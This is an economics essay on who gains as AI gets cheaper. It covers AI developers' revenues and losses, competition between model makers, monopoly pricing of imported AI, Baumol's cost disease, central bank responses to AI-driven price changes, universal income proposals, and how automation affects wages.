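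Many customers seem to have done the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Anthropic's share prospectus that its net revenue retention was about 900%, so existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions and discounts took only about $600 million off the company's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is about 3.5% of the quarter's revenue, in a period when the cost of a given performance level would have nearly halved on Epoch AI's trend. The two figures measure different things, because a better model at the old price doesn't count as a price reduction, but the gap suggests that customers took most of the gain as better AI and little as smaller bills.

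CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* explains rising spending on AI by the Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper and people use so much more of it that they spend more in total. For lower prices alone to cause this, a 10% price cut has to raise use by more than 10%. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), the economists Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues estimated that the short-run response was only just above that threshold. If they are right, better models and new uses explain more of the growth in spending than lower prices do.

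Some buyers may also have stopped increasing their spending. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that the businesses that spend most on AI reached their peak spending in July 2026, based on Ramp's payment data from more than 85,000 American businesses. 赵, in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, interprets Ramp data as showing that use is still growing fast while spending is flat at best, because open models are taking a larger share.

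### Who is making money

The two largest independent developers both lost money in the third quarter of 2026, though on very different scales.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating loss, including pay in shares | $0.6 billion | about $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

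The OpenAI figures come from documents it gave investors, which newspapers later obtained. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Anthropic's adjusted margin excludes pay in shares and charitable charges. The companies also count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic books $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, while OpenAI may book only $80. This makes Anthropic's sales look larger by comparison, but the difference is far too small to explain the gap in losses.

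Anthropic attributed its loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power that it rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the same point about the first half of the year, when the company reported a loss of about $80 billion but had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion.

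Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026). That money went to the companies that own data centres, and through them to chip makers, builders and power companies. Among these suppliers, Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, kept about 62% of its revenue as operating profit in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and Amazon's cloud division kept about 37% in 2024. Both figures predate the spending of 2026, but they indicate that the profit in this chain goes to companies well upstream of the model developers.

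Scarcity explains much of the high price of AI chips. Demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and when supply can't grow quickly, buyers bid the price up to whatever the chips are worth to them. Competition between model developers doesn't lower this part of what users pay for AI, because every developer has to pay it too. More chips would help, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped twice as much computing capacity in the third quarter as in the second.

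Developers are trying to secure capacity years in advance. Anthropic has signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. About half of the total is due by the end of 2030. In the twelve months to September 2027, $69.8 billion is due, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so the company needs to keep growing to pay its computing bills. About $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions such as partners' financing or comes with a right to cancel. OpenAI has signed computing deals that assume revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*.

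### What losses today say about prices later

One worry is that AI companies sell below cost to win customers and will raise prices once their rivals have gone, but an overall loss doesn't prove that a company is selling below cost. Suppose a developer takes in $10 billion, spends $6 billion running its models for customers and spends another $14 billion developing new ones. It loses $10 billion, even though its sales bring in $4 billion more than it spends serving customers. If running the models cost $12 billion instead, extra sales would add to the loss, and the developer would have to raise prices or cut running costs to make a profit.

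Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its computing bill in the third quarter, down from 2.08 times in the second. Revenue therefore more than covered the company's computing costs, including the computing that went into new models. Sacra, an investment research firm, warns that the bill includes more than serving customers, so the ratio doesn't show the profit on each sale. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed for a similar comparison.

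Even so, a developer can't stop paying for new models, because a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, according to PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026). Close rivals can push a model's price down towards the cost of running it, and then nobody recovers the development cost. Investors will eventually want that money back, which will require higher markups, fewer firms, cheaper development or some other source of revenue. OpenAI has looked for other revenue by running adverts in ChatGPT since February 2026. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by August the adverts were bringing in about $1 billion a year, roughly 2% of the company's annualised revenue.

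Excluding pay in shares, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, so it would break even if it charged 2.09 times as much and lost no customers. If it raised prices that much and costs kept falling 47% a quarter, a buyer who wanted only today's performance would be paying today's price again in under four months. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since some of the measured fall may be price cuts that investors are paying for. It also doesn't apply to a firm whose work needs the newest model.

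### Forces towards competition

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it or rent it out. The developer can't take it back or raise its price later. The cost of running the best open model therefore limits what anyone can charge for similar performance. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. Tabarrok thinks this threatens the leading developers less than it seems to, because their own cheaper models also keep falling in price. Buyers gain whether the lower prices come from open models or from the leading developers.

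The leading developers' models also get similar ratings from users. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives their scores in March 2026 on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481, while the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had 1,449 and 1,424. On this kind of scale, these scores mean that voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. Votes on single answers are a poor guide to long pieces of work, where differences may be larger. The report also found that the gap between open and closed models had widened again in 2025.

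Customers do switch between AI companies. Anthropic's quarterly revenue exceeded OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI then recovered with better models and what The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) called "aggressive price cuts". In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that some companies were reconsidering their AI bills and looking into cheaper models.

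The economist Andrey Fradkin studied switching between models in *Demand for LLMs* (2025), using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers can reach many companies' models through one connection. New models gained users quickly, but their use levelled off within weeks. Many applications used several models at once. Some releases mostly took business from rivals, while others mostly brought in new use. Fradkin concluded from this that models differ enough for their makers to keep some control over prices. OpenRouter makes switching easy, so its customers probably switch more than most AI customers do.

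### Forces towards concentration

Developing a leading model is expensive however many people use it, and a high fixed cost leaves room for fewer firms. In the earlier market, with demand P = 100 − Q and a marginal cost of $40, there is room for five firms if each must also cover $100 of fixed cost, and the price is $50. If the fixed cost rises to $400, there is room for only two firms and the price is $60. If the number of buyers also quadruples, there is room for five again. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's computing bill grew nearly fivefold and its revenue twelvefold, so demand has so far grown faster than costs, at least for the company that gained most.

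Long contracts for computing power favour firms that can sign them, because newcomers have to rent at the higher short-notice price. But these contracts can also make competition fiercer for a while. A company that has committed to paying for a data centre loses money on every idle chip, so it has a strong reason to cut prices until the chips are busy.

Switching is harder for a large company than for an application on OpenRouter. PitchBook's analyst argues that Anthropic's real protection is Claude Code, its programming tool, which customers have built into their software testing and compliance systems. The analyst puts its share of the enterprise coding market at 54%. This is a case to investors for why a company might be worth buying, but the mechanism is plausible. Big customers also have bargaining power, and Anthropic depends on them. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers brought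 in 74% of its revenue over the year to September, an average of $2.2 million each.

AI companies that control other markets have a further advantage. A company that owns a phone operating system, an office software suite or valuable data can give its own AI access to users or information that rivals can't buy. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* that a good AI application may fail because it can't reach customers, and that a single bottleneck anywhere between chips and applications can keep prices high for the final buyer.

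### A country that imports its AI

Athey and Scott Morton focus on a country that buys its AI from a foreign company with market power. In their model, one sector has many firms that sell slightly different products, and AI can replace their unskilled workers. The other sector, which might be care or teaching, doesn't use AI. The supplier charges each firm an access fee plus a fee for each unit the firm produces. When the firms adopt AI, their unskilled workers all move to the other sector, where each extra worker adds less output than the last, so unskilled wages fall.

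The supplier can raise its fees until a firm would do equally well with the old method. Each firm considers only its own costs, not the effects on wages or on the money leaving the country. Every firm can therefore be right to adopt AI while the country loses.

A numerical example helps. Let the country have equal numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, and let each sector receive half of all spending. The firms that can use AI start with equal amounts of both kinds of labour and add 50% to their marginal cost. In the other sector, output is the square root of skilled times unskilled labour. AI costs nothing to supply, and the foreign company spends its fees on the other sector's output. With everything set to 100 before AI, the model gives:

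| | AI sold at cost | AI sold by a foreign monopolist |
|---|---|---|
| The country's real income | 128 | 100 |
| Skilled workers' real wage | 179 | 129 |
| Unskilled workers' real wage | 77 | 75 |

The monopolist's most profitable fees cost the country about 13% of its income, which leaves it with the same income it had before AI. Skilled workers still gain, but unskilled workers are slightly worse off than with cheap AI. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm". A higher fee raises prices without bringing back any of the old jobs, because firms in this model either use AI fully or not at all. If firms set prices at twice their costs instead of one and a half times, the country ends up about 3% poorer than it was without AI.

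Regulating only one fee achieves little. If the government in the example bans the access fee, the supplier raises its other fee by about a fifth and loses only 1% of its revenue, and the country gains 2%. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a government would have to restrain both fees and also help displaced workers become productive elsewhere. They acknowledge a drawback, since high profits may fund better AI.

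The result depends on there being only one seller. If an open-weight model can do the same work, the foreign company can't charge much more than the cost of running that model, and the country moves towards the first column. The economic model also assumes that all displaced workers find other jobs, which is too optimistic. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that it can represent a country with its own AI companies if their profits don't spread widely through the economy, though such a country can at least tax those profits.

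### What users gain beyond what they pay

Much of the benefit from AI doesn't show up in anyone's accounts, because many people use it free or would pay more than they do. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated this consumer surplus in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, a Wall Street Journal article of August 2025. They asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and the average answer was $98. Multiplying that by about 82 million users and twelve months gives roughly $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion of American revenue for the main sellers. On these figures, users received more than 90% of the combined total.

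That ratio is probably too high. People usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and consumer surplus depends on what they would pay. A few people who name very large sums can also raise the average. Most ChatGPT users decline to pay $20 a month for the better version, which is hard to reconcile with a value of $98, although the free version may already give them most of what they want. The question was about giving up every AI service, so the answers are weak evidence of how much any one company could charge while its rivals stay cheap or free.

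The comparison with revenue is also flawed because OpenAI and Anthropic both lost money in 2024, so investors were paying for part of what users enjoyed and may not keep doing so. But the estimate leaves out the benefits to firms and their customers, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has since more than doubled. The gains also vary widely around the average. Someone who uses AI for several hours a day may get thousands of dollars of value a year from it, while someone who never uses it gets nothing directly, even if it has taken over part of their job.

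## Goods that stay scarce, and the general price level

Even if firms passed on every dollar that AI saved them, some household bills would hardly change. How much that matters depends on what people buy. The average American household spent $81,905 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026). The last column below is a rough judgement and doesn't come from the survey.

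| Spending | Share of total | What could keep the price up |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter, such as rent and mortgage interest | 21.5% | Land, building rules |
| Transport | 16.5% | Fuel, repairs, insurance |
| Pensions and personal insurance | 12.4% | Mostly saving, not a purchase |
| Food at home | 7.9% | Land, energy |
| Healthcare | 7.9% | Staff time, licences |
| Furniture, supplies and household services | 6.4% | Staff time for the services |
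| Utilities | 6.0% | Energy |
| Restaurants and other food away from home | 5.1% | Staff time |
| Entertainment | 5.0% | Limited seats at live events |
| Clothing | 2.5% | Little |
| Education | 1.9% | Staff time, licences |
| Everything else | 6.9% | Varies |

The survey counts only what households pay themselves, not employers' contributions to health insurance or the taxes that pay for schools, so the country spends more on care and teaching than the table shows. Between 2004 and 2024, food's share of household spending fell slightly, from 13.3% to 12.9%, while the shares for housing and healthcare rose, according to USDA's *Food accounted for 12.9 percent of U.S. households' expenditures in 2024*.

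### Why some prices would not follow AI down

Suppose an hour of work produces either ten shirts or one haircut, and people can choose either job. An hour must then earn the same in both, so a haircut costs as much as ten shirts. Now AI helps each shirt maker produce 40 shirts an hour. If shirts still sell for $2, shirt makers can earn $80 an hour instead of $20, and nobody will cut hair for less. The price of a haircut rises from $20 to $80 even though barbers work no faster than before. This is Baumol's cost disease, in which services that depend on human time become more expensive when productivity rises elsewhere. People are still richer, because an hour's pay buys either four times as many shirts as before or the same one haircut.

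The "disease" requires employers to compete for workers. The barber's pay rises because shirt makers would otherwise hire the barber away. If AI made shirts without any workers, the former shirt makers would look for work as barbers, which could push down both barbers' pay and the price of haircuts. Something like this happens to unskilled workers in Athey and Scott Morton's model. Expensive human services are therefore partly a sign that workers are sharing in the gains.

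As people get richer, they also spend more of their income on such services. *What will be scarce?*, by the economist Alex Imas, cites a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributed more than three-quarters of past shifts in spending between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap, and because people could eat only so much, they spent the money they saved on other things.

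Land is scarce because nobody can make much more of it. Suppose a new house costs $400,000, half for the plot and half for the building, and robots cut the cost of building by 80%. The house then costs $240,000 if the plot keeps its price. But every buyer now has $160,000 to spare, and if they all use it to compete for the best locations, the price rises back towards $400,000. Taller buildings, faster transport and looser planning rules would give buyers more places to choose from, so they would keep more of the saving.

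Energy could eventually become much cheaper if robots build solar farms and power lines, but for now AI is raising its price. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that American electricity output was flat for more than a decade but has grown by more than 2% a year since 2024, largely because of data centres, and that consumer electricity prices were 4.6% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier. In September 2026 the House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for a bill to make data centres pay for the extra energy costs they cause. The bill stalled in the Senate with 57 of the 60 votes it needed, as 吳 (2026) reports in *AI軍備競賽推升美國經濟 高盛示警通膨恐推高0.5個百分點*.

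Rules can also keep prices up. If the law requires a licensed doctor to sign each prescription, the patient still has to pay the doctor even if an AI makes the diagnosis for free. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas said that licensing and the need for someone to answer for mistakes would keep people in jobs such as law whatever AI can do. The economist Phil Trammell replied that these barriers are temporary, because AI-run systems that work much better will tend to replace the existing ones. He may be right, but he didn't say when, and households will have to keep paying for the doctor until then.

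Finally, people value some goods because others can't have them or because a person provides them. In an experiment by Imas and Kristóf Madarász, people would pay roughly twice as much for the same product once they learned that a random group of others could not get it. In another experiment, by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people valued an art print by a human 44% more if it was the only copy, and a print that involved AI 21% more. Imas expects the same preference to protect teaching, nursing and hospitality. Art prints are weak evidence about nursing, though, and some people may prefer care from a patient machine that is available at 3 a.m. The argument is stronger for goods that show rank. If everyone's income doubles, the price of front-row seats can double without any more people getting one.

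### What a partly cheaper basket is worth

Suppose a household always buys the same basket of goods. AI lowers the price of a share s of its spending by a fraction d, and the rest keeps its price. The basket now costs 1 − sd of what it did, so real income rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − sd).

If the goods that make up 40% of spending halve in price, the same basket of purchases costs 80% of what it did, and real income rises by 25%. If those goods become free, the basket still costs 60% of what it did, and real income rises by 67%, which is the most that progress in making those goods can add.

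But households buy more of what has become cheaper, so a price cut is worth more to them than if they kept buying the same basket. The table shows the gain under three assumptions about how readily they switch, when the price cut covers 40% of their spending.

| How readily households switch to the cheaper goods | Price halves | Price falls 90% | Goods become free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 25% | 56% | 67% |
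| A little (elasticity of substitution 0.5) | 28% | 89% | 178% |
| Enough to keep spending 40% on them (elasticity 1) | 32% | 151% | No limit |

The 67% ceiling therefore applies only to a fixed basket. The "no limit" entry is hard to believe, because nobody can eat or watch an unlimited amount. Food is more like the middle row, where the goods' share of spending falls from 40% to 17% once their price has dropped by 90%, and later price cuts matter less.

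Optimists dispute that 60% of the basket stays expensive. Rogelberg (2026) describes Elon Musk's vision of robots that outnumber people and provide health care and other services. Robots could also build homes and power plants. This view has some historical support. A string quartet still needs four players, but recordings have made it almost free to hear one.

The 2025 survey shows how much the gain depends on which prices fall. Groceries, clothes, furniture, household supplies, vehicles and entertainment make up about 25% of spending. If AI and robots halved their prices, households buying a fixed basket would have 15% more real income. The share rises to 68% with healthcare, education, energy, restaurants, household services, vehicle upkeep and the building part of shelter, assuming that buildings account for half of shelter spending and land for the other half. Halving all these prices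 would raise real income by 52%. If all these goods and services became free, $30,000 would buy about what $95,000 buys today. That is still a little short of Vinod Khosla's forecast for 2040, although households that switched towards the free goods would do better.

### Why average prices may not fall

These gains depend on relative prices, meaning what one thing costs compared with another. The general price level is the average price of everything people buy, and inflation is the rate at which it rises. Central banks have a lot of control over the general price level, at least over several years.

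Many central banks aim for inflation of 2% a year. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Elon Musk, the accidental monetarist?* explains that they do this by adjusting an overnight interest rate, which affects borrowing costs throughout the economy. If AI pulls average prices down, these banks cut their rates. People then borrow and spend more, and prices and wages rise until inflation is back at 2%. AI-made goods still become cheaper relative to other goods, but the other goods become more expensive in dollars.

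Suppose the items that make up 40% of spending in the basket halve in price and, for simplicity, that the bank wants to keep average prices level.

| | Before AI | Bank lets average prices fall | Bank keeps average prices level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods that AI makes cheaper | $40 | $20 | $25 |
| Other goods | $60 | $60 | $75 |
| Whole basket | $100 | $80 | $100 |
| Baskets a year on a wage of $40,000, rising to $50,000 in the last column | 400 | 500 | 500 |
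| Baskets a year on a fixed payment of $15,000 | 150 | 187.5 | 150 |

The worker gains 25% in both cases, but the person on the fixed payment gains only if average prices fall. If average prices stay the same, this person saves $15 on each basket from cheaper AI goods but spends $15 more on rent and haircuts. Raising the payment in line with consumer prices wouldn't help, because those prices haven't risen. For people who live on a universal income to share the gain, the payment would have to rise with average incomes.

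Even the worker's raise isn't certain. The central bank can keep total money income growing, but shareholders may receive all of the increase. A worker who loses the job and has no shares may also get none of it.

Central banks have good reasons for their target. If prices and wages fall, a family that owes $200,000 must repay it from a smaller income. Interest rates also can't go far below zero, so a central bank has trouble stopping prices from falling once they start. Jang's *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing* supports a target for nominal GDP, the country's total spending in dollars. If the bank keeps that growing at 5% a year and output grows by 2%, prices rise by about 3%. If AI lifts output growth to 7%, prices fall by about 2%, but total income in dollars keeps rising, so most people can still pay their debts. People on fixed payments would benefit directly from the lower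 prices. Lenzu, a New York Fed economist, sees no need to change central banks' objectives, but warns that AI makes it harder to tell a temporary upswing from a lasting rise in what the economy can produce.

### What AI is doing to prices now

AI is adding to American inflation. In October 2026 Goldman Sachs estimated that AI contributed about 0.45 percentage points to core PCE inflation, which measures the rise in consumer prices excluding food and energy. The bank expected the contribution to reach 0.5 points at the end of 2026 and fall to 0.1 by the end of 2027.

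| Source of the pressure | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|
| Software and accessories | About 0.20 points, mostly a quirk of measurement |
| Parts for computers and other consumer electronics | About 0.15 points over the next year |
| Electricity | 0.05 to 0.10 points |
| Industrial metals | About 0.05 points |

Goldman Sachs regards only about half of the 0.45 points as real. Its economists argue that American statisticians give too much weight to "software and accessories", a category that includes memory chips, because some of the purchases it counts are by businesses. The economists also object that the price index makes no allowance for AI features that improve the software. The category makes up 5% of the core goods index but accounted for 60% of core goods inflation in the six months to April 2026, according to GSFM's *Computer Software And Accessories Impact On Core PCE Inflation*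 (2026).

The other half reflects higher prices that people do pay. Goldman's Megan Peters calculated in July that demand from data centres had pushed the price of some memory chips up more than tenfold since early 2025. Makers of consumer electronics, including Apple and Dell, have announced price rises of up to 25%. Lichtenberg lists increases of 30% for a personal Microsoft 365 subscription, 50% for an Adobe photography plan and 45% for QuickBooks accounting software. Peters expected AI to add only about 0.1 points to inflation in other rich countries, the Star-Telegram reported, so part of the American problem is specific to American statistics.

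Goldman's earlier estimates were 0.3 points in May and just over 0.2 in July, so the figure varies considerably with the method and chip prices. The bank still expects AI to lower inflation once productivity gains become widespread.

Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is less sure that the pressure will fade by itself. He told Hoffman and Goswami (2026), in *AI is an inflation problem, Fed's Goolsbee says*, that price increases were spreading to parts of the economy unrelated to data centres. By November he was also blaming the boom for rising service prices, according to CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says*. He reasoned that companies are spending on data centres while consumers spend the wealth they expect from AI, and both can happen before AI produces much. Schneider (2026) reports in *Goolsbee says the Fed's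 job right now is to keep AI surge* that he made this point on the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in September for the first time in three years, to between 3.75% and 4%, mainly in response to stubborn inflation, which also came from tariffs and oil.

Fortune reported in April 2026 that two St. Louis Fed economists, Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan, had described this mechanism. In their account, households that expect AI to raise their pay spend more today, firms that expect it to cut costs invest more today, and demand outruns supply. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), published on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, makes the same point about the companies building AI. It reports that in the third quarter of 2025 the largest American technology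 companies spent more on investment than they earned from operations for the first time.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (2026), Salem Abo-Zaid, an economist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, combined data on AI patents, investment, capital and data centres into a quarterly index of AI activity and estimated how much of inflation moved with it. By this estimate, AI added an average of about 0.2 percentage points to annual inflation between 2007 and 2025, and more in recent years. The figure was close to 1 point when AI was measured by capital alone, and not distinguishable from zero when it was measured by patents alone.

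Abo-Zaid also found that since late 2022 producer prices have risen about 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year faster in industries whose work is more exposed to AI. But Highfill and Samuels found slower price growth in AI-intensive industries. The results probably differ in part because Abo-Zaid grouped industries by whether AI could do their tasks, while Highfill and Samuels grouped them by whether their firms used it.

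The UMBC estimate of AI's present effect is the less reliable of the two, because data-centre building accelerated in the same years as the pandemic shortages and the energy shock, and a regression on one country's inflation can't fully separate their effects. Abo-Zaid's projection that AI could raise long-run inflation by 1 point over ten years also depends on the Federal Reserve tolerating the increase.

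### Will output outrun the money?

Musk defends a universal high income by arguing that output will outgrow the money supply. He repeated this forecast in June 2026 and said the result would effectively be deflation, according to Fortune. *Reason* opposes his plan but agrees that AI will push prices down.

His argument relies on an identity that economists write as

MV = PQ.

In the equation MV = PQ, M is the amount of money, V is its velocity (how many times a year the average dollar is spent on output), P is the average price and Q is the quantity of output. Both sides equal total spending, so the equation is always true. It implies that inflation is roughly the growth of money, plus the growth of velocity, minus the growth of output. Milton Friedman held that lasting inflation requires money to grow faster than output (Fortune, 2022). If output grows faster than money and velocity stays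 the same, prices fall, but the equation can't be used to predict how fast output will grow.

Suppose the government prints enough money to send 250 million adults $1,000 a month, or $3 trillion a year. The American money supply, as measured by M2, was about $22 trillion at the start of 2026, so the payments alone would increase it by about 14% in the first year. If velocity stayed constant, output would also have to grow by 14% to keep prices level, compared with 2% or 3% in an ordinary year. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030 implies output growth of only about 10% a year. A payment large enough to call "high", say $5,000 a month, would increase the money supply by two-thirds in a year.

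If the government raises the $3 trillion through taxes instead of printing it, the money supply stays the same, and taxpayers lose the spending power that recipients gain. Total spending still rises a little, because people with less money tend to spend more of each extra dollar. If taxpayers would have spent 60 cents of each dollar and recipients spend 90, spending rises by $0.9 trillion. This increase happens once, when the programme starts, while printing adds another $3 trillion to the money supply every year. The effect of borrowing is between the two, because lenders give up money now but expect it back with interest.

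Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has long advocated UBI, makes this case against Musk in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*. He thinks Musk's forecast is possible but calls relying on it year after year "wishful thinking". He argues that the government will at some point have to reduce richer people's spending to make room for what recipients buy, and that well-targeted taxes are the best way to do this. He supports a high UBI, so his objection is to the missing taxes.

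Sanjeev Sanyal, a former economic adviser to India's finance ministry, rejects the plan. He wrote that AI would create new jobs in the medium term, that it would not produce enough to rule out inflation, and that a universal high income would bankrupt any government that tried it, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*. A government that prints its own money can always pay its bills in that currency, so its people would face inflation rather than a bankrupt government. The warning fits better for a government that borrows, or one that doesn't control its currency. Sanyal's point about new jobs is a reason to doubt that the cheques will be necessary, but it has little bearing on whether they would raise prices.

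#### Rents can rise when average prices don't

In the same article, Pratyush Rai, the chief executive of an AI company, raised the separate problem that everyone with a high income cheque would compete for the same houses, land and schools. Imagine a town with 1,000 homes and no room for more. Each household starts to receive $1,000 a month and wants to put $200 of it towards a better home. A household can move to a better home only if another moves to a worse one, so they outbid each other until rents have risen by about $200 a month. Landlords end up with a fifth of the money, and everyone lives where they did before. Where builders can add homes at today's cost, rents need not rise for long.

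Average inflation could still be zero if robots were making other things cheaper. Dramé (2026), in *What Would Henry George Say?*, accepts Musk's argument for goods whose supply can expand but rejects it for land. Henry George, a nineteenth-century writer, wanted to pay citizens a dividend out of rising land values, which is one reason economists keep returning to land taxes.

Funding the cheques by taxing people in the same town would make prices rise less, because the taxpayers would have less to spend. Price rises also depend on whether sellers have spare capacity. A large cash trial in rural Kenya raised local prices by only about 0.1% on average, but that is weak evidence about a city that is short of homes.

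#### When Musk would be right

One version of Musk's idea works. In a growing economy, a central bank with a 2% inflation target has to let the money supply grow, and the state could in principle give the new money to citizens. If output grows by 10% a year and velocity is steady, the money supply can grow by about 12% a year without pushing inflation above the target. On a money supply of $22 trillion, that is $2.6 trillion, or about $10,600 for each adult in the first year. With ordinary output growth of 2.5%, it would be about $4,000.

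Both figures are upper limits. Commercial banks create most new money when they make loans, so the state could issue all new money only if banks stopped creating it. But the amount would grow with the economy. After ten years of 10% growth, it would reach about $27,000 a year in today's prices, which begins to resemble what Musk promised.

He would therefore be right if output grew at an extraordinary rate for about a decade, the cheques started small and grew no faster than the economy allowed, and robots could produce most of what recipients wanted to buy, including homes. Timing also matters, because a household can spend a cheque the week it arrives, while a new power station or apartment block takes years to build. AI investment is already adding more to demand than AI adds to output. Printing money for the cheques in 2026 would have added to inflation while the Federal Reserve was raising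 interest rates to bring it down.

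## What cheaper goods are worth to people who lose their earnings

Real income is money income divided by prices, so a large enough loss of income outweighs the gain from cheaper goods. A worker who earns $60,000 a year, then loses the job and lives on a universal payment of $12,000 a year, has lost 80% of their money income. Prices would also have to fall by 80% for the payment to buy what the wage did. The table assumes that people with jobs pay back their own universal payment in tax.

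| What happens to someone who earned $60,000 | New income | Fall in prices needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Finds another job at $45,000 | $45,000 | 25% |
| Lives on the payment with a partner who still earns $60,000 | $72,000 for the couple, down from $120,000 | 40% |
| Lives on the payment alone | $12,000 | 80% |
| Has no income | $0 | No fall is enough |

Someone in the last row gains only from goods that are free, such as the AI doctor that Vinod Khosla has suggested. People with savings do better, because $50,000 in the bank buys twice as much if prices halve.

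Khosla's forecast for 2040 implies that prices will fall by 70% to 90%, so the $12,000 payment would buy what $40,000 to $120,000 buys today. But a worker's wage stops on a single day, while prices would take about 19 years to fall by 80% at the pace needed for a 70% fall by 2040, and about ten years at the pace needed for a 90% fall. If prices fell only for the 68% of household spending that AI and robots could plausibly make cheaper, the payment would buy no more than $37,500 does today, even if all those goods became free. Rent of $1,000 a month would use up the whole payment.

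People who keep most of their income would benefit from cheaper goods. How many people will do so depends on how AI affects the demand for labour, which economists disagree about.

### The case that workers gain

Caselli and Manning (2019) make the best theoretical argument for optimism in *Robot arithmetic*. They show that new technology raises the average real wage as long as investment goods, such as machines and computers, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. In the data they cite, investment goods had been getting relatively cheaper.

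To illustrate their reasoning, suppose a firm makes a product that sells for $100, using two hours of work at $30 an hour and $40 of machine time. Then someone invents a method that needs one hour of work and $60 of machine time. At the old wage it costs $90, so every firm switches. Each now makes $10 on every sale and wants to expand, which takes more machines and more workers. Firms can get more machines at the going rate, but the number of workers is fixed, so firms bid up the wage until it reaches $40 an hour and the profit is gone.

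The new method halves the labour in each product but raises pay by a third. Labour's share of the price falls from 60% to 40% even though pay rises, so a falling labour share doesn't prove that workers are worse off. Displaced workers find jobs because the economy now produces twice as much with the same number of people.

The idea is older than Caselli and Manning knew. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces it to a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, who asked why machines had not replaced people as they had replaced working horses.

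The gains go to whatever is scarce, and in this model only labour is scarce. Three assumptions ensure this:

- Firms compete, so they can't keep the gain as profit.
- Doubling every input doubles output (constant returns to scale), so production doesn't depend on something else in fixed supply, such as land.
- Savers supply as much capital as firms want at a constant interest rate.

The next table shows how the example changes when each assumption fails. In the third and fourth rows, the $15 claim applies whichever method a firm uses.

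| Situation | Machine time | Other claims on the $100 | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | $40 | $0 | $30 |
| New method, all assumptions hold | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| Firms gain market power and keep $15 of each sale | $60 | $15 | $25 |
| Owners of land or a rare mineral collect $15 of each sale | $60 | $15 | $25 |
| The rush for machines makes them 25% dearer | $75 | $0 | $25 |

The longer working paper, Caselli and Manning (2017), notes that the results still hold when firms charge markups, as long as the markups stay constant. Markups have risen faster in American industries that hired more for AI skills, which is some reason for concern. The working paper also gives an example of a scarce input. If robots need a rare earth, the owners of the rare earth could take the gains.

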